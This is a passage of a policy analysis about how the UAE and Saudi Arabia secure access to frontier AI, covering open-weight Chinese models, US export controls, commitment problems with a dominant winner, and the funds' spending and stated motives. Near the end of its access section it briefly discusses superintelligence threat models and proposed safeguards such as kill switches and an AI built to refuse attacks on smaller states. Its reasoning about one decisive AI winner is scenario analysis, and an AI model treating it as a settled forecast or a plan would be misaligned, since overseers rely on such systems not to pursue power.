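Open-weight models give the Gulf a form of access that Washington cannot easily take away. OpenAI handles each request its customers send and can stop serving them, but anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can copy them, adapt them with further training and run them without contacting the developer again. American export licences do not affect weights that a Chinese company has published and a Saudi company has already downloaded.

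Liu cites a Hugging Face report that in almost every month of 2026, the largest and best-performing Chinese open model was bigger than any released by an American laboratory. Liu also cites a Bloomberg report that users had downloaded Alibaba's open models more than 3 billion times in six months. Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model seriously, but they show how easily Chinese models spread.

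A downloaded model still needs chips to run. The largest K2 Horizon model needs about 848 gigabytes of memory when run with an add-on that speeds up its answers, according to Local Model Watch's *「K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-Uno-Plus」テキスト生成モデル* (2026). An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so one copy would need at least eleven chips, and a national service would need many copies. Washington therefore keeps some power over open models through the hardware. It could not easily disable chips already in Riyadh, but it could stop Humain from replacing or adding to them.

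Having a model's weights also does not entitle the holder to the next version. When Artificial Analysis listed the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open-weight model in October, its developer had not yet released the weights. Chinese developers could delay longer or stop releasing weights, for commercial reasons or because Beijing told them to. In that case, K2 Horizon's training data and code would give Abu Dhabi a better starting point, since engineers could use them to train a successor. Even the best open model in October scored 12 points below Claude Opus 5.5, and frontier developers have better models that they have not released.

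### A fallback, a bargaining chip or a business

The models could serve as a fallback if American companies stopped supplying the Gulf. A ministry that lost ChatGPT could move translation, document searches and routine questions from the public to K2 Horizon or humain-m3, using chips already in the country. The events of June 2026 make this precaution sensible. It would be much less useful if AI gave someone a decisive advantage, because a state with an older model would be outmatched along with everyone else. An ordinary worry about interrupted service therefore explains this insurance better than the three premises of the ambitious reading do.

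Ties with China could also improve the Gulf states' bargaining position. Humain can credibly tell American companies that it has another source of models, because it has already used one. It cannot make the same threat about the chips it needs to run those models, and Washington may punish it for trying. G42 gave up Huawei in part because it wanted American technology more. Humain announced its MiniMax partnership openly while it still depended on American licences. It is unclear from the public evidence whether it meant this as a signal to Washington or simply expected no trouble.

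The best-supported explanation for the Arabic models is that the two states want to lead in their own language. A dialect model such as Falcon-Emirati serves a market too small to be a priority for most American companies. Humain presented humain-m3 as part of its commitment to strengthening Arabic AI and as a contribution to frontier technology worldwide, according to 钛媒体's *沙特Humain借力中国MiniMax，推出阿拉伯语AI模型*. Local developers still face competition, including from OpenAI, which has worked on a ChatGPT for the UAE government.

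K2 Horizon is a general-purpose model family rather than an Arabic product, so the reasons for building it are different. Xing told Reuters that he wanted to set a standard for truly open models and show policymakers that open models can perform competitively. Reuters linked the release to the UAE's wish to become a global AI hub, and a well-regarded open model could help by attracting researchers and companies. The release does not fit well with seeking dominance, because the institute is giving its methods to all its competitors.

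## Whether access would survive another country's victory

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have bought most of their access from American companies, under permissions that Washington can withdraw. Those companies have good reason to treat their Gulf partners well while they need the region's capital and electricity. But a winner that could outmatch every rival might no longer need Emirati money or Saudi electricity, and could keep for itself what it had promised to share. The bet on access would therefore pay off if AI turned out to be a good ordinary business, but fail if AI gave one winner a decisive advantage, which is the outcome the ambitious reading says the bet was made for.

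### A promise the winner could break

Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a party cannot bind itself now to a promise that it will later have the power and a reason to break. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) used the idea to explain why states fight even though war is costly and both sides could usually find a settlement they preferred. One explanation it gives is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. Another is that they sometimes cannot credibly promise to uphold the settlement.

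*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, which applies Fearon's argument to AI, also describes a third explanation for war that Fearon found less convincing, which is that some prizes cannot be divided. The gains from AI are easy to divide, since a company can split its profits into shares and allocate its computing time by the hour. The Gulf states would struggle to get anyone to enforce the division.

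Suppose MGX owns 1% of a developer worth $1 trillion, a claim of $10 billion. The developer honors the claim because cheating MGX would cost it $15 billion in Gulf investment and cheap electricity. If the developer then wins a decisive prize and its value rises to $100 trillion, MGX's claim is worth $1 trillion, and the threat of losing $15 billion no longer deters the developer from cheating. Courts would normally protect the claim too, but only while the winner, or the government behind it, still had to obey them.

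Access would also depend on how quickly the leader pulled ahead. Over twenty years, the Gulf states could sell shares, raise rents and renegotiate. If it took only a year or two, they would be relying on a promise being kept when they had little left to offer.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (Amadori et al., 2025) uses the term "Vassal's Wager" for a smaller state's strategy of allying itself with a superpower and hoping that the superpower wins. The wager requires the superpower to develop superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid an extremely destructive war with its rivals. If each condition had an independent four-in-five chance of being met, all three would be met only about half the time. Even then, according to the paper, the ally would have "absolutely no recourse" against the winner, including when the winner breached its sovereignty. The follow-up, *How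 middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, describes the ally as hoping that the winner will respect its sovereignty.

That conclusion follows almost directly from their assumption that access to AI capabilities overwhelmingly determines geopolitical outcomes. They also want smaller states to band together to prevent superintelligence, so they have a reason to stress how poor the alternatives are. They accept that events are much harder to predict if progress levels off before AI can automate its own research. But even then, they expect smaller states to lose diplomatic leverage if companies based in the superpowers automate large parts of their economies.

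Rendall and colleagues think a decisive advantage could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy". Anarchy here means that no authority stands above states. A small state can then play larger ones off against each other, but in a hierarchy it could only petition the dominant state.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) is more optimistic about the UAE, calling it "a valued partner, not a vassal state" because Abu Dhabi used its capital, energy and geopolitical position to negotiate good terms. The paper also describes aligning with one superpower as a bet that it will stay willing and able to provide access. Both judgements can be right, since the favourable one is about a period when the United States still wants partners.

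### Four kinds of access under three outcomes

| Kind of access | Several companies share a large market | One company leads | One government controls the leading system | Quickest way to lose it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shares in developers | Pay an ordinary return | Pay very well if the fund owns the leader | Compensation at best | Nationalisation |
| Chips on home soil | Earn rent or fees | Earn more if the leader is short of computing | Still run, but age without replacements | Refusal of new chips |
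| Right to use models | Several suppliers, all under US law | One supplier sets the price | Whatever that government permits | Export order |
| Political protection | Helps with licences | Helps with licences | Decides what the rest is worth | Change of policy |

If several companies shared the market, Gulf states would keep most of what they have bought, and competition would hold down the price of using it. *How can the middle powers avoid getting...*, an essay from the research group Forethought, points out that producers of general-purpose technologies often capture only a small fraction of the gains. The rest goes to owners of what is needed to use the technology, such as factories and expertise. Thin profits for developers would hurt MGX but help every ministry and company in the UAE that buys AI services.

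Competition among American suppliers would not protect the Gulf from Washington, because the same export law binds them all. Anthropic switched off its two best models in June 2026 in response to a US government letter that gave no specific details of the security concern, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood the concern to be a way to bypass one model's safeguards, which it thought too minor to justify a recall.

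The order did not cover Anthropic's older models, so customers lost only its best ones. But they could not simply have switched to OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had restricted it to vetted partners at the US government's request, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls after 18 days, once Anthropic had agreed to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public again but limited Mythos 5 to pre-approved US government organisations and members of a security programme, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

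Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) warns that Washington could go on to allow different countries different versions of the same model. The UAE's contracts with OpenAI could then stay in force while the product fell behind what Americans were using.

If one company led, the value of MGX's portfolio would depend on which one, and that company could ration its service to customers everywhere. In *Cut Off*, a May 2026 essay, Leicht argues that economic as well as security constraints will soon limit access to the best models. A state that hosts data centres has bargaining power when computing is scarce, because it can ask for part of the capacity in return for hosting them.

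Shareholders could still sue if the leading company's managers took the profits for themselves, although minority owners cannot normally force a company to pay dividends. A company whose AI gave it a decisive advantage might be able to ignore the courts. The US government would probably intervene well before then, so one company's lead could turn into government control.

If the US government nationalised a developer, the Constitution would require it to pay for the property it took, and courts usually set the payment at market value on the day of the taking. MGX would get roughly what its shares were worth that day, which could be a good return, but nothing from the system's later earnings. If the government instead ordered suppliers to stop serving foreigners, MGX would keep its shares but the UAE would lose the service. A court would rarely punish a supplier for obeying such an order.

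The government could also take only part of a company. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that President Trump and other officials favour buying stakes in AI companies, after the government took 10% of the chipmaker Intel. If a developer issued new shares to give the government 10%, a fund's 1.1% stake would shrink to 0.99%. The fund would lose very little money, but it would share ownership with the authority that decides which foreigners may use the product.

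Washington's power over the chips in Abu Dhabi lies in its ability to refuse replacements. G42's exemption expires automatically in April 2027 unless BIS acts, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that the July rule may not survive a change of leadership in Washington. If the rule were revoked, a court would probably not restore it, because export law largely exempts such decisions from ordinary judicial review.

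If the Chinese government controlled the leading system, the UAE's record of siding with Washington would count against it. Saudi Arabia might do slightly better because of Humain's work with MiniMax, but a commercial contract for one Arabic model is a weak basis for expecting access from China.

### Models that nobody outside can buy

A developer might also keep its best models to itself. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Staff are discussing whether to reserve future models for internal use, and some want the companies to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and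 OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

A developer could withhold a model on safety grounds without breaking any promise to the Gulf. Some advisers want smaller states to ask for commercial parity, which means that any model on sale in the United States must also be on sale to them. Parity would not help them get a model that is not on sale anywhere. The developer could use the model privately to design drugs or write software and sell the results, so its shareholders might still do well. Customers in Abu Dhabi would keep using an older model as the gap between it and the newest one widened. A developer that thought its newest model too dangerous to release would also be unlikely to run it in a data centre in the Gulf.

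The US government might still get to use developers' most advanced models. Sobhan describes a voluntary arrangement, created by an executive order in June, in which developers offer these models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. The UAE wants to be one of those partners. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, argued that trusted partners should be included in the process rather than simply have controls imposed on them, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

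Secrecy also makes Fearon's first explanation, private information, relevant. MGX can read Anthropic's financial filings, but it would not learn from them how strong the unreleased models are. Abu Dhabi might therefore not know when it was about to lose its bargaining power, and could miss its last good chance to ask for better terms.

### What a host can hold on to

The main reply to the objection comes from older work on oil and mining. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain". A foreign company has the stronger negotiating position before it invests, because the host government wants its money. Once the company has spent that money on a mine it cannot move, the host can raise taxes, demand a share or take the mine over. The Gulf states have gained from this shift as hosts. Saudi Arabia, for example, took over Aramco from its American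 owners in stages between 1973 and 1980.

A foreign tenant cannot easily move a data centre full of chips, but Vernon's argument also depends on who has sunk the money. At Stargate UAE the host probably owns the chips, so OpenAI could leave with much less to lose, and G42 would have to find another customer for several billion dollars' worth of hardware. If G42 became an American company, foreigners would own more of the machines in Abu Dhabi, and the emirate would be closer to the position of Vernon's hosts.

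The bargain also weakens the UAE's position by placing Emirati money in the United States. The data centres the UAE has promised to support there must be at least as large as those it builds at home, according to Al Majalla's *The AI alliance rewriting Washington's Gulf strategy*. Each gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would therefore tie up Emirati money in another gigawatt under American jurisdiction. Both governments would have something to lose from a quarrel, but the United States would have the stronger position because it also has the chip designers.

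A host country would gain less from seizing a data centre than from seizing an oil field. Oil keeps its value in the ground, while chips fall behind newer ones within a few years and need spare parts and software from the same companies the host seized them from. A copy of a frontier model's weights would be worth more than the chips, and may be harder to protect in the Gulf, where Just Security argues that the US government now has less visibility and legal authority. But a host could threaten to take the weights only once, and a government with a decisive system could avoid the risk by keeping it at home.

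Energy is a better source of lasting leverage. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* reports that data centres used 4.4% of America's power in 2023, a share projected to triple by 2028, while permits and overloaded grids delay new sites. It describes the Gulf states as increasingly indispensable to AI's expansion. A winner with superintelligence would still need electricity, and might find it easier to buy some from Abu Dhabi than to build all the capacity it needs at home.

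War has weakened that case. Just Security estimates that the UAE took about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data centre before the war, compared with two years in the United States. With a six-month delay, 10% higher construction costs and war insurance at 0.5% of the investment each year, returns in the UAE would probably fall below American ones. By April, insurers were charging ten times that rate, though only on the small amounts they would cover. Calling the Gulf "indispensable" therefore seems too strong. Buyers can turn to other places with sun, gas or nuclear power, and a winning country would need the Gulf less if it had more time to build.

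### Washington's control of the hubs

A host country's leverage also has to be weighed against that of whoever controls the network. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that global economic networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, and that states with power over those hubs can use them to gather information or cut others off. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over the others.

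According to Farrell and Newman, the state must have both effective jurisdiction over the hubs and suitable institutions at home. The United States meets both conditions in AI. The leading chip designers and frontier developers are under its jurisdiction, and the Commerce Department already runs a licensing system. Washington has used that system in both ways Farrell and Newman describe, by cutting off Anthropic's models and obtaining a view into G42's clusters.

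Abu Dhabi controls only a small part of this network. OpenAI could operate without Stargate UAE, but the UAE has no comparable source of chips for its next data centre, and G42 has already given up Huawei as a supplier.

A state that uses its hubs this way gives others a reason to avoid them. A.J. Bhadelia of the AI developer Cohere told Axios that governments plan to work with American suppliers where they can and "build around what we can't". Cohere would gain from such plans, so Bhadelia was not neutral. But alternatives to Nvidia's chips or OpenAI's models would take years to build, which is too slow if the prize arrives soon.

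### Ways to make the promise hold

A promise of access is more credible if the country relying on it can still punish a breach after the balance of power has shifted. Forethought lists ways for smaller states to secure access in the meantime, including hosting data centres, using so much AI that cutting them off would hurt the companies supplying it, investing in developers and backing American foreign policy. The UAE is already doing all of these. But Forethought wants states to get access guarantees in return for their investments, and MGX has no publicly known guarantee.

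*Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* recommends signing such deals with companies rather than with Washington. Unrelated disputes can derail treaties, while a company with a large data centre abroad would lobby to keep its customers there. The June order only partly supports this idea. Anthropic objected publicly and regained its customers' access within three weeks, but it had obeyed the order within hours. A developer can be a useful advocate for Abu Dhabi in Washington even if it cannot protect the emirate from such an order.

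Forethought also discusses a much more drastic safeguard, in which the countries that supply the United States with chips and chip-making equipment would demand kill switches on American data centres. They could then destroy the machines if Washington withdrew their access once it had superintelligence. The Gulf states have less to trade for such a concession because they supply neither chips nor the tools to make them. They mostly offer money, which a developer can spend before it wins.

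The last of these proposals is to build the winning AI system so that it refuses to attack smaller states or interfere with their sovereignty. Forethought doubts that this could bind the United States, because it would work only if the country could not retrain the system, switch it off or build another. Other governments would struggle to verify this, and Americans might well refuse to give a machine so much power permanently.

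A stake in an AI developer can be worth buying even if the developer might not honour it after winning, provided the stake is cheap enough. For example, a $1 billion stake might be worth $100 billion if the developer won decisively and paid its shareholders. If the developer had a 10% chance of winning, and a 10% chance of paying shareholders if it won, the expected value would be $1 billion. The stake would then break even before counting what it would earn if AI were merely a good business. MGX can also sell its Anthropic shares at any time before the outcome is clear.

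Giving up control is harder to justify this way, because Abu Dhabi could not easily take back a majority stake in G42 after selling it.

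## What the spending reveals about Gulf expectations

The size of the Gulf's AI investments is weak evidence of whether its rulers expect a decisive prize, because a small chance of an enormous prize can justify the same spending as a good chance of a large but ordinary industry. Their choice of co-investors and their stated reasons for investing are somewhat better evidence.

### Why the price does not show the size of the prize

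An access bet breaks even when

price = q × h × a × V

Here q is the chance that the prize exists, h is the chance that the winner honours the investor's access, a is the share the investor has secured, and V is the value of the prize.

A fund that spends $25 billion on a 1% share would break even if there were a 5% chance of a $100 trillion prize and a 50% chance that the winner paid its shareholders (5% × 50% × 1% × $100 trillion = $25 billion). It would also break even on a 50% chance of a $5 trillion market in which it was certain to be paid. The second case requires only an industry worth a little over three times Anthropic's value at its offer price, rather than a decisive prize.

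An outsider who knows the price and the share can work out only that q × h × V comes to $2.5 trillion, where q is the chance that the prize exists, h is the chance that the winner pays, and V is the value of the prize. On the ambitious reading, a lower h means the fund must expect a larger prize. If the fund put both q and h at 5%, its $25 billion would break even only on a prize of $1 quadrillion, several times what the world produces in a year. A ruler who takes the commitment problem seriously therefore needs either extraordinary expectations or some other reason to invest.

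The funds seldom set the price. MGX generally pays what the other investors in a funding round pay, so its purchase shows only that it thinks the shares are worth at least that much. A Gulf fund would reveal more by accepting a price that ordinary investors had refused, which may happen with OpenAI. *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI was seeking $30 billion from Emirati funds and the American asset manager BlackRock, at a price OpenAI had set itself. If BlackRock refused that price and Abu Dhabi accepted it, Abu Dhabi would presumably be paying for something besides the return.

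The share of its wealth that a state invests looks more informative, but it can mislead too. The Kelly criterion, a standard rule for sizing bets, sets that share at

f = p − (1 − p) / b

where p is the chance of winning and b is the profit on each dollar if the bet wins. In the decisive-prize case, $25 billion turns into $1 trillion, so b is 39. A ruler who thought the prize twice as likely as the price implied (10% instead of 5%) would put p at 5%, and the rule would have him invest about 2.6% of the state's wealth. In the ordinary case, $25 billion turns into $50 billion, so b is 1. A ruler who put the chance at 55% instead of 50% would invest 10%.

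The second ruler is barely more optimistic than the price implies, yet he invests almost four times as much because his bet usually pays off. So the size of an allocation doesn't show whether a ruler believes in a decisive prize. The rule is based only on the growth of wealth, and a state that feared domination might invest more than the rule implies, as insurance.

### AI's share of the funds' assets

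MGX's chief investment officer, Ali Osman, said in April 2025 that the firm would invest $8 billion to $10 billion a year (Semafor, *Abu Dhabi's MGX sees US on the 'bleeding edge' for AI technology*, 2025). That November, Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told reporters at the White House that the kingdom would spend around $50 billion on chips in the short term (Senate Democrats, transcript, *President Trump Holds a Bilat with Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia*, 2025). PIF, which would probably have to provide much of that money, had a $925 billion portfolio in April 2026 (The National, 2026).

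| Commitment | Amount | Compared with | Share | Source for the amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MGX's planned investment per year | $8–10bn | Mubadala's $385bn | 2.1–2.6% | Semafor |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 megawatts | $7.6bn (estimate) | Mubadala's $385bn | 2.0% | Epoch AI |
| Stargate UAE, full gigawatt | $37.9bn (estimate) | Mubadala's $385bn | 9.8% | Epoch AI |
| Humain's purchase of xAI shares | $3bn | PIF's $925bn | 0.3% | Humain |
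| Saudi chip purchases, "short term" | About $50bn | PIF's $925bn | 5.4% | Senate Democrats |

The Emirati percentages overstate how much of Abu Dhabi's wealth is at risk, because other investors supply part of MGX's money, G42 can borrow, and Mubadala is only one of the emirate's sovereign funds. But five years at $10 billion a year would come to 13% of Mubadala's present assets. Mubadala, which founded MGX, invested around $30 billion in a recent year, according to a news video on Dailymotion, so MGX's annual plan is about a third of that. Osman called MGX's role a "drop in the water" compared with the trillions of dollars he expected the industry to need.

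A rise in share prices can also change these proportions without anyone deciding to invest more. MGX's $20 billion gain on Anthropic equals 5% of Mubadala's assets and is about twice what MGX had planned to spend on all its deals in a year.

Saudi Arabia's $50 billion figure is a statement of intent. The day after the crown prince mentioned it, Washington approved chips for Humain worth at most about $1 billion. But PIF has invested large sums before. According to the Saudi bank SAB, it put about 750 billion riyals ($200 billion) into domestic projects between 2021 and 2025, around 70% of its investment in that period. That implies total investment of some $57 billion a year. Humain's xAI purchase was about 5% of that annual total, and the $50 billion would use up most of it.

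### What the decision-makers have said

Nobody who runs or speaks for the funds appears to have said publicly that AI will let one country outmatch all the others. Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, has come closest. In January 2026 he predicted a consolidated world with "a few predominant models" (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*). In July he warned a United Nations meeting in Geneva that AI could become "tyrannical" by reinforcing existing concentrations of power (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *UAE AI Minister Pushes for Guardrails to Keep AI From Becoming 'Tyrannical'*).

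Both remarks are about concentrated power, but a few dominant models would still compete with each other. Al Olama also had Emirati models to offer his listeners. In January he was promoting them to countries that cannot build their own, some of which were presumably among the more than 100 countries and organisations represented in Geneva.

Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, talks about a race more readily. In an interview at Davos in January 2026, he said it would be a mistake for the United States and its allies to pause AI development, because others would continue and "we risk losing influence and market share" (Reddy, 2026, *UAE a global leader in artificial intelligence, says G42 CEO*). Losing market share is a commercial setback, much less serious than being outmatched. Xiao also had reason to describe the race as Washington does, because G42 was waiting for its first batch of the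 most advanced American chips and he had just shared a stage with the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, according to a press release from G42 (2026).

Xiao also told the same interviewer that only a handful of large companies would keep investing heavily in infrastructure for training models, and that G42's opportunity lay in serving users. These remarks support the premise that others will lead. Fortune (2025) similarly wrote that the UAE "isn't trying to 'win' the AI race" but wants a seat at the table.

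Mohammed bin Salman came close to describing a bet on access in the Oval Office, when he called America's work on emerging technologies "a game changer for America" and added that "we want to be part of it". But he was sitting beside President Trump, who was about to sell him fighter jets, so he may have been trying to please his host. He could also expect the technology to change America's economy without expecting it to give America power over everyone else.

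More of the public statements concern national standing. Sheikh Tahnoon, whose expectations probably matter most in Abu Dhabi, has said little in public about what AI will lead to. After he met Amazon's chief executive in January 2025, he posted on X about investing in AI. The headline of Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed* (2025) described this as strengthening the UAE's position. Xiao told a technology fair in October 2025 that AI should be among a government's top three priorities, "maybe even top one" (Dayanand, 2025, *Sam Altman and Peng Xiao say the real AI divide is about access*). He sells AI to governments, as does OpenAI, whose head, Sam Altman, appeared with him.

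Al Olama told a start-up audience in Dubai that the next 50 years would decide whether the UAE strengthened its global position or became one of many countries competing for a smaller share, according to Frontier Enterprise's *AI as national policy*. That time frame suggests he does not expect AI research to speed itself up and settle the contest within a few years.

The people who manage the money mostly talk about growth and returns. According to the transcript of a December 2025 investor conference, the Milken Institute's *Michael Milken in Conversation with His Excellency Khaldoon Khalifa Al Mubarak* (2025), Mubadala's Al Mubarak said he disliked the word "bets" and preferred "educated, strategic moves". He listed renewable energy, semiconductors and AI as sectors the UAE had entered early because it expected them to succeed and help the economy grow. Some of his listeners were potential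 clients, since Mubadala also manages other people's money for a fee.

MGX's chief executive, Ahmed Yahia, said in September 2025 that its goal was "boosting productivity and fostering sustainable economic growth for all" (The National, 2025). When MGX bought more of OpenAI at a $300 billion valuation, Abu Dhabi's media office cited OpenAI's product momentum and revenue growth, according to The National. Neither statement was likely to worry a co-investor or an American regulator.

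Yasir Al-Rumayyan, the governor of Saudi Arabia's PIF, listed AI as one strategic sector beside gaming and renewable energy when he presented a five-year plan to potential partners, according to Fast Company Middle East. Humain's Tareq Amin has talked about customers, stock-market listings and conditions for start-ups. He needs to raise money and fill data centres, so he would probably say these things whatever he privately expected.

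Gulf rulers could still privately believe that AI offers a decisive prize. A ruler who believed this would have good reason to keep quiet, because saying so could raise the price of the shares he wanted and make Washington more suspicious of him.

### Other motives and what they predict

A rich state could invest in AI for several reasons besides gaining a decisive advantage. These reasons overlap, but each would lead to some behaviour that the others wouldn't.

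| Motive | Behaviour it predicts | Behaviour that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of a decisive prize | Paying to make access binding, and keeping as much of each stake as possible | Sharing stakes with outsiders when the state could pay |
| Financial return | Attention to price, spreading money across rivals, selling when shares look expensive | Paying more than other investors for the same asset |
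| Income after oil | Building companies, jobs and exports at home | Neglecting the domestic industry for shares abroad |
| American security guarantee | Buying American, and giving things up to please Washington | Choosing Chinese suppliers when American ones would do |
| Regional rivalry | Matching or outbidding neighbours | Investing alongside them |
| Prestige | Large, visible projects | Large purchases at undisclosed prices |
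| Domestic control | Local hosting, and AI built into services the state runs | Spending that gives no influence at home |

### The UAE

MGX's decision to raise outside money is the strongest behavioural evidence against a belief in the decisive prize. According to Dailymotion, MGX's partners receive carried interest, which is usually about 20% of a fund's profit. If outsiders put $1 billion into a developer whose value then rose a hundredfold, they would receive about $80 billion and MGX's side about $20 billion. Abu Dhabi would have kept the whole $100 billion if it had used its own money.

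Mubadala invests enough each year that it could probably have supplied much of what the outsiders contributed. Selling most of the upside makes more sense for a manager who expects good returns and wants fees and less risk. The extra money may also have bought goodwill from developers, which could raise h but doesn't guarantee access.

MGX's purchase at Anthropic's listing also fits an ordinary investor, though less closely. Varghese reported that, according to an MGX spokesperson, buying over several rounds had kept the fund's average entry valuation attractive. That is a price-conscious investor's reasoning, but buying at a $1.5 trillion valuation raised the average. Still, Bloomberg reported orders for nearly seven times the shares on offer, so MGX did not need a strategic reason to want them. MGX's sales would be better evidence of its motives. Osman described a five- to ten-year view,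 and if MGX kept holding after that, at prices other investors thought too high, it would look less like an ordinary investor.

Financial return doesn't explain everything the UAE does. Xiao told CNN in January 2024 that G42 didn't "really care" whether every portfolio company promised a great cash return, and that companies without an AI plan didn't belong in the portfolio, according to MEED's *AI will disrupt every sector says G42 head* (2024). He has admitted that near-term returns are a challenge in Africa, but G42 is building there anyway. Al Olama says the UAE wants to offer other countries AI models without seeking profit. The African projects and the models could bring the UAE influence or later business even if no one wins a decisive prize.

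The need for income after oil explains the campus better than it explains the shares. A G42 press release carried by TradingView (2025) cites a projection that AI will add up to 14% of the UAE's GDP by 2030, or about $100 billion. But Yahia planned to put 70–80% of MGX's portfolio into American projects, according to UAE Preferred's *MGX to Invest Up to 80% of Portfolio Into US Projects* (2025). Dividends and capital gains from those projects could replace some oil revenue, but the projects would employ few people in Abu Dhabi. Sultan Al Jaber, who runs the state oil company ADNOC, told a Washington audience in May 2026 that "the AI race is an electron race", according to Circuit (2026). That argument suits a country with energy to sell, because supplying power would earn money whoever trained the best model.

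The American share of MGX's portfolio also fits a wish for protection, since *UAE Preferred* links it to the $1.4 trillion pledge. However, a fund with no political aims would also put most of its AI money in the United States, because most frontier developers are there. The UAE's concessions are better evidence of that wish, because an ordinary investor would not remove Huawei equipment, give American officials a view of its data centres and discuss selling control of G42. *Sheikh Tahnoon in Washington* (Soliman, 2025) describes a relationship with technology at its core after Tahnoon met President Trump's team that March. The UAE would obviously want American protection against Iran even if AI disappoints, so these concessions do not require a belief that AI will pay off either.

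There is little evidence of regional rivalry. MGX and Humain joined the same xAI round, and Dina reports that regional sovereign funds invested in MGX's own fund, although some of those may belong to Abu Dhabi. Xiao says he does not see the other Gulf states as competitors, but he added that Abu Dhabi had started the region's AI movement years earlier, so he may be a little more competitive than he says.

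Prestige plainly matters for the campus. Al Olama and Al Mubarak have both compared its area to Monaco's, and Al Mubarak added that the first phase already contained almost one and a half times as much steel as the Eiffel Tower. Prestige matters less for the shares, since MGX does not publish what it pays for most of them, though it did tell Bloomberg how much it had gained on Anthropic.

Domestic control could explain some of the hosting and the local models. Abu Dhabi residents use a government app called TAMM for 1,100 services, including medical records, property and their children's school reports. Al Mubarak presents the app as a convenience, but it also gathers a great deal of information about people in one state-run system. Al Shouk reported that Sheikh Saif bin Zayed, the interior minister, described AI, family values and strong security as together making the country an "Emirati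 fortress". A government with these aims would want computing and data at home, but would have no particular reason to buy 1% of Anthropic.

### Saudi Arabia

Mohammed bin Salman has given a more specific economic reason for AI than anyone in Abu Dhabi. He told reporters at the White House that the kingdom could run short of workers and would need "a lot of computing power to replace jobs in the long term" if its economy was to keep growing. Falling oil income gives him another reason to want new industries. Brent crude was then about $65 a barrel, down roughly 15% that year, and Aramco had just reported lower revenue, according to The National (2025). Humain's data centres, Arabic models and conditions for start-ups all fit this explanation. Its xAI stake fits less well by itself, but Humain combined it with a plan to build computing capacity for xAI in the kingdom.

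The crown prince also went to Washington for protection. CSIS's *Saudi Arabia's Mohammed bin Salman Got a Lot from Trump* lists a chip deal, a strategic defence agreement and major non-NATO ally status among the results of the visit. He did not get the mutual defence treaty that CSIS calls the ultimate insurance against an Iranian attack. He publicly raised a pledge to invest $600 billion in the United States to "almost $1 trillion", without saying how long it would take. PIF now plans to keep only about 20% of its portfolio, or $185 billion, abroad. Even if all of that were in the United States, the pledge would be more than five times as large. Other Saudi investors, or purchases of American goods, would have to make up most of it.

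Humain's work with the Chinese company MiniMax counts somewhat against the security explanation. A government that cared only about pleasing Washington would have asked an American company for an Arabic model, even at a higher price.

Rivalry has slightly more support as an explanation for Saudi Arabia's spending than for the UAE's, because Saudi Arabia meant Project Transcendence to put it ahead of its neighbours. Yet the kingdom is letting Abu Dhabi's Khazna plan a data centre in Dammam. Prestige would help explain Humain's targets of several gigawatts, which are far beyond what it has financed. A wish for domestic control would explain buying a locally run Arabic model, but so would an ordinary wish for good Arabic software.

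PIF's spending restraint is the best test of how urgent the Saudi leadership thinks AI is. The fund has told its companies to draw less on the state. In September 2025 the crown prince said he would "cancel or radically change" targets in Vision 2030, his plan for the economy after oil, and Al-Rumayyan said PIF would put "must-haves" ahead of "good-to-haves", according to Steptoe. Annahar's *Public Investment Fund 2026–2030 strategy* describes losses on some major projects, more expensive funding and growing debt.

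This restraint is hard to reconcile with expecting a decisive prize soon. A government that expected one would borrow more or sell other assets to buy its share before the price rose. Instead, PIF wants to "crowd in private capital", according to its presentation in American foreign-agent filings (PIF, 2026). Humain's search for outside investors is part of the same policy and, as at MGX, would leave the state with a smaller share of any prize. PIF, at least, is short of cash, which could explain the policy.

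Money cut from Neom, the kingdom's planned desert city, could end up in data centres, since Al-Rumayyan named fast-moving technologies such as AI among the reasons for reassessing PIF's investments. But AI does not dominate the fund's new strategy. Only the last of PIF's seven objectives for 2026–2030 mentions it by name, as a means of running the fund efficiently.

PIF is also cutting the share of its portfolio held abroad, which could include shares in American developers, from a peak of 30% to 20%. At the fund's current size, the difference is about $92 billion. The remaining $185 billion is more than sixty times what Humain paid for its xAI shares, so the new ceiling leaves Saudi Arabia ample room to buy shares in other frontier developers, at least those willing to take its money. So far it has mostly chosen to spend on computing at home.

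## What a funder who does not race does to race models

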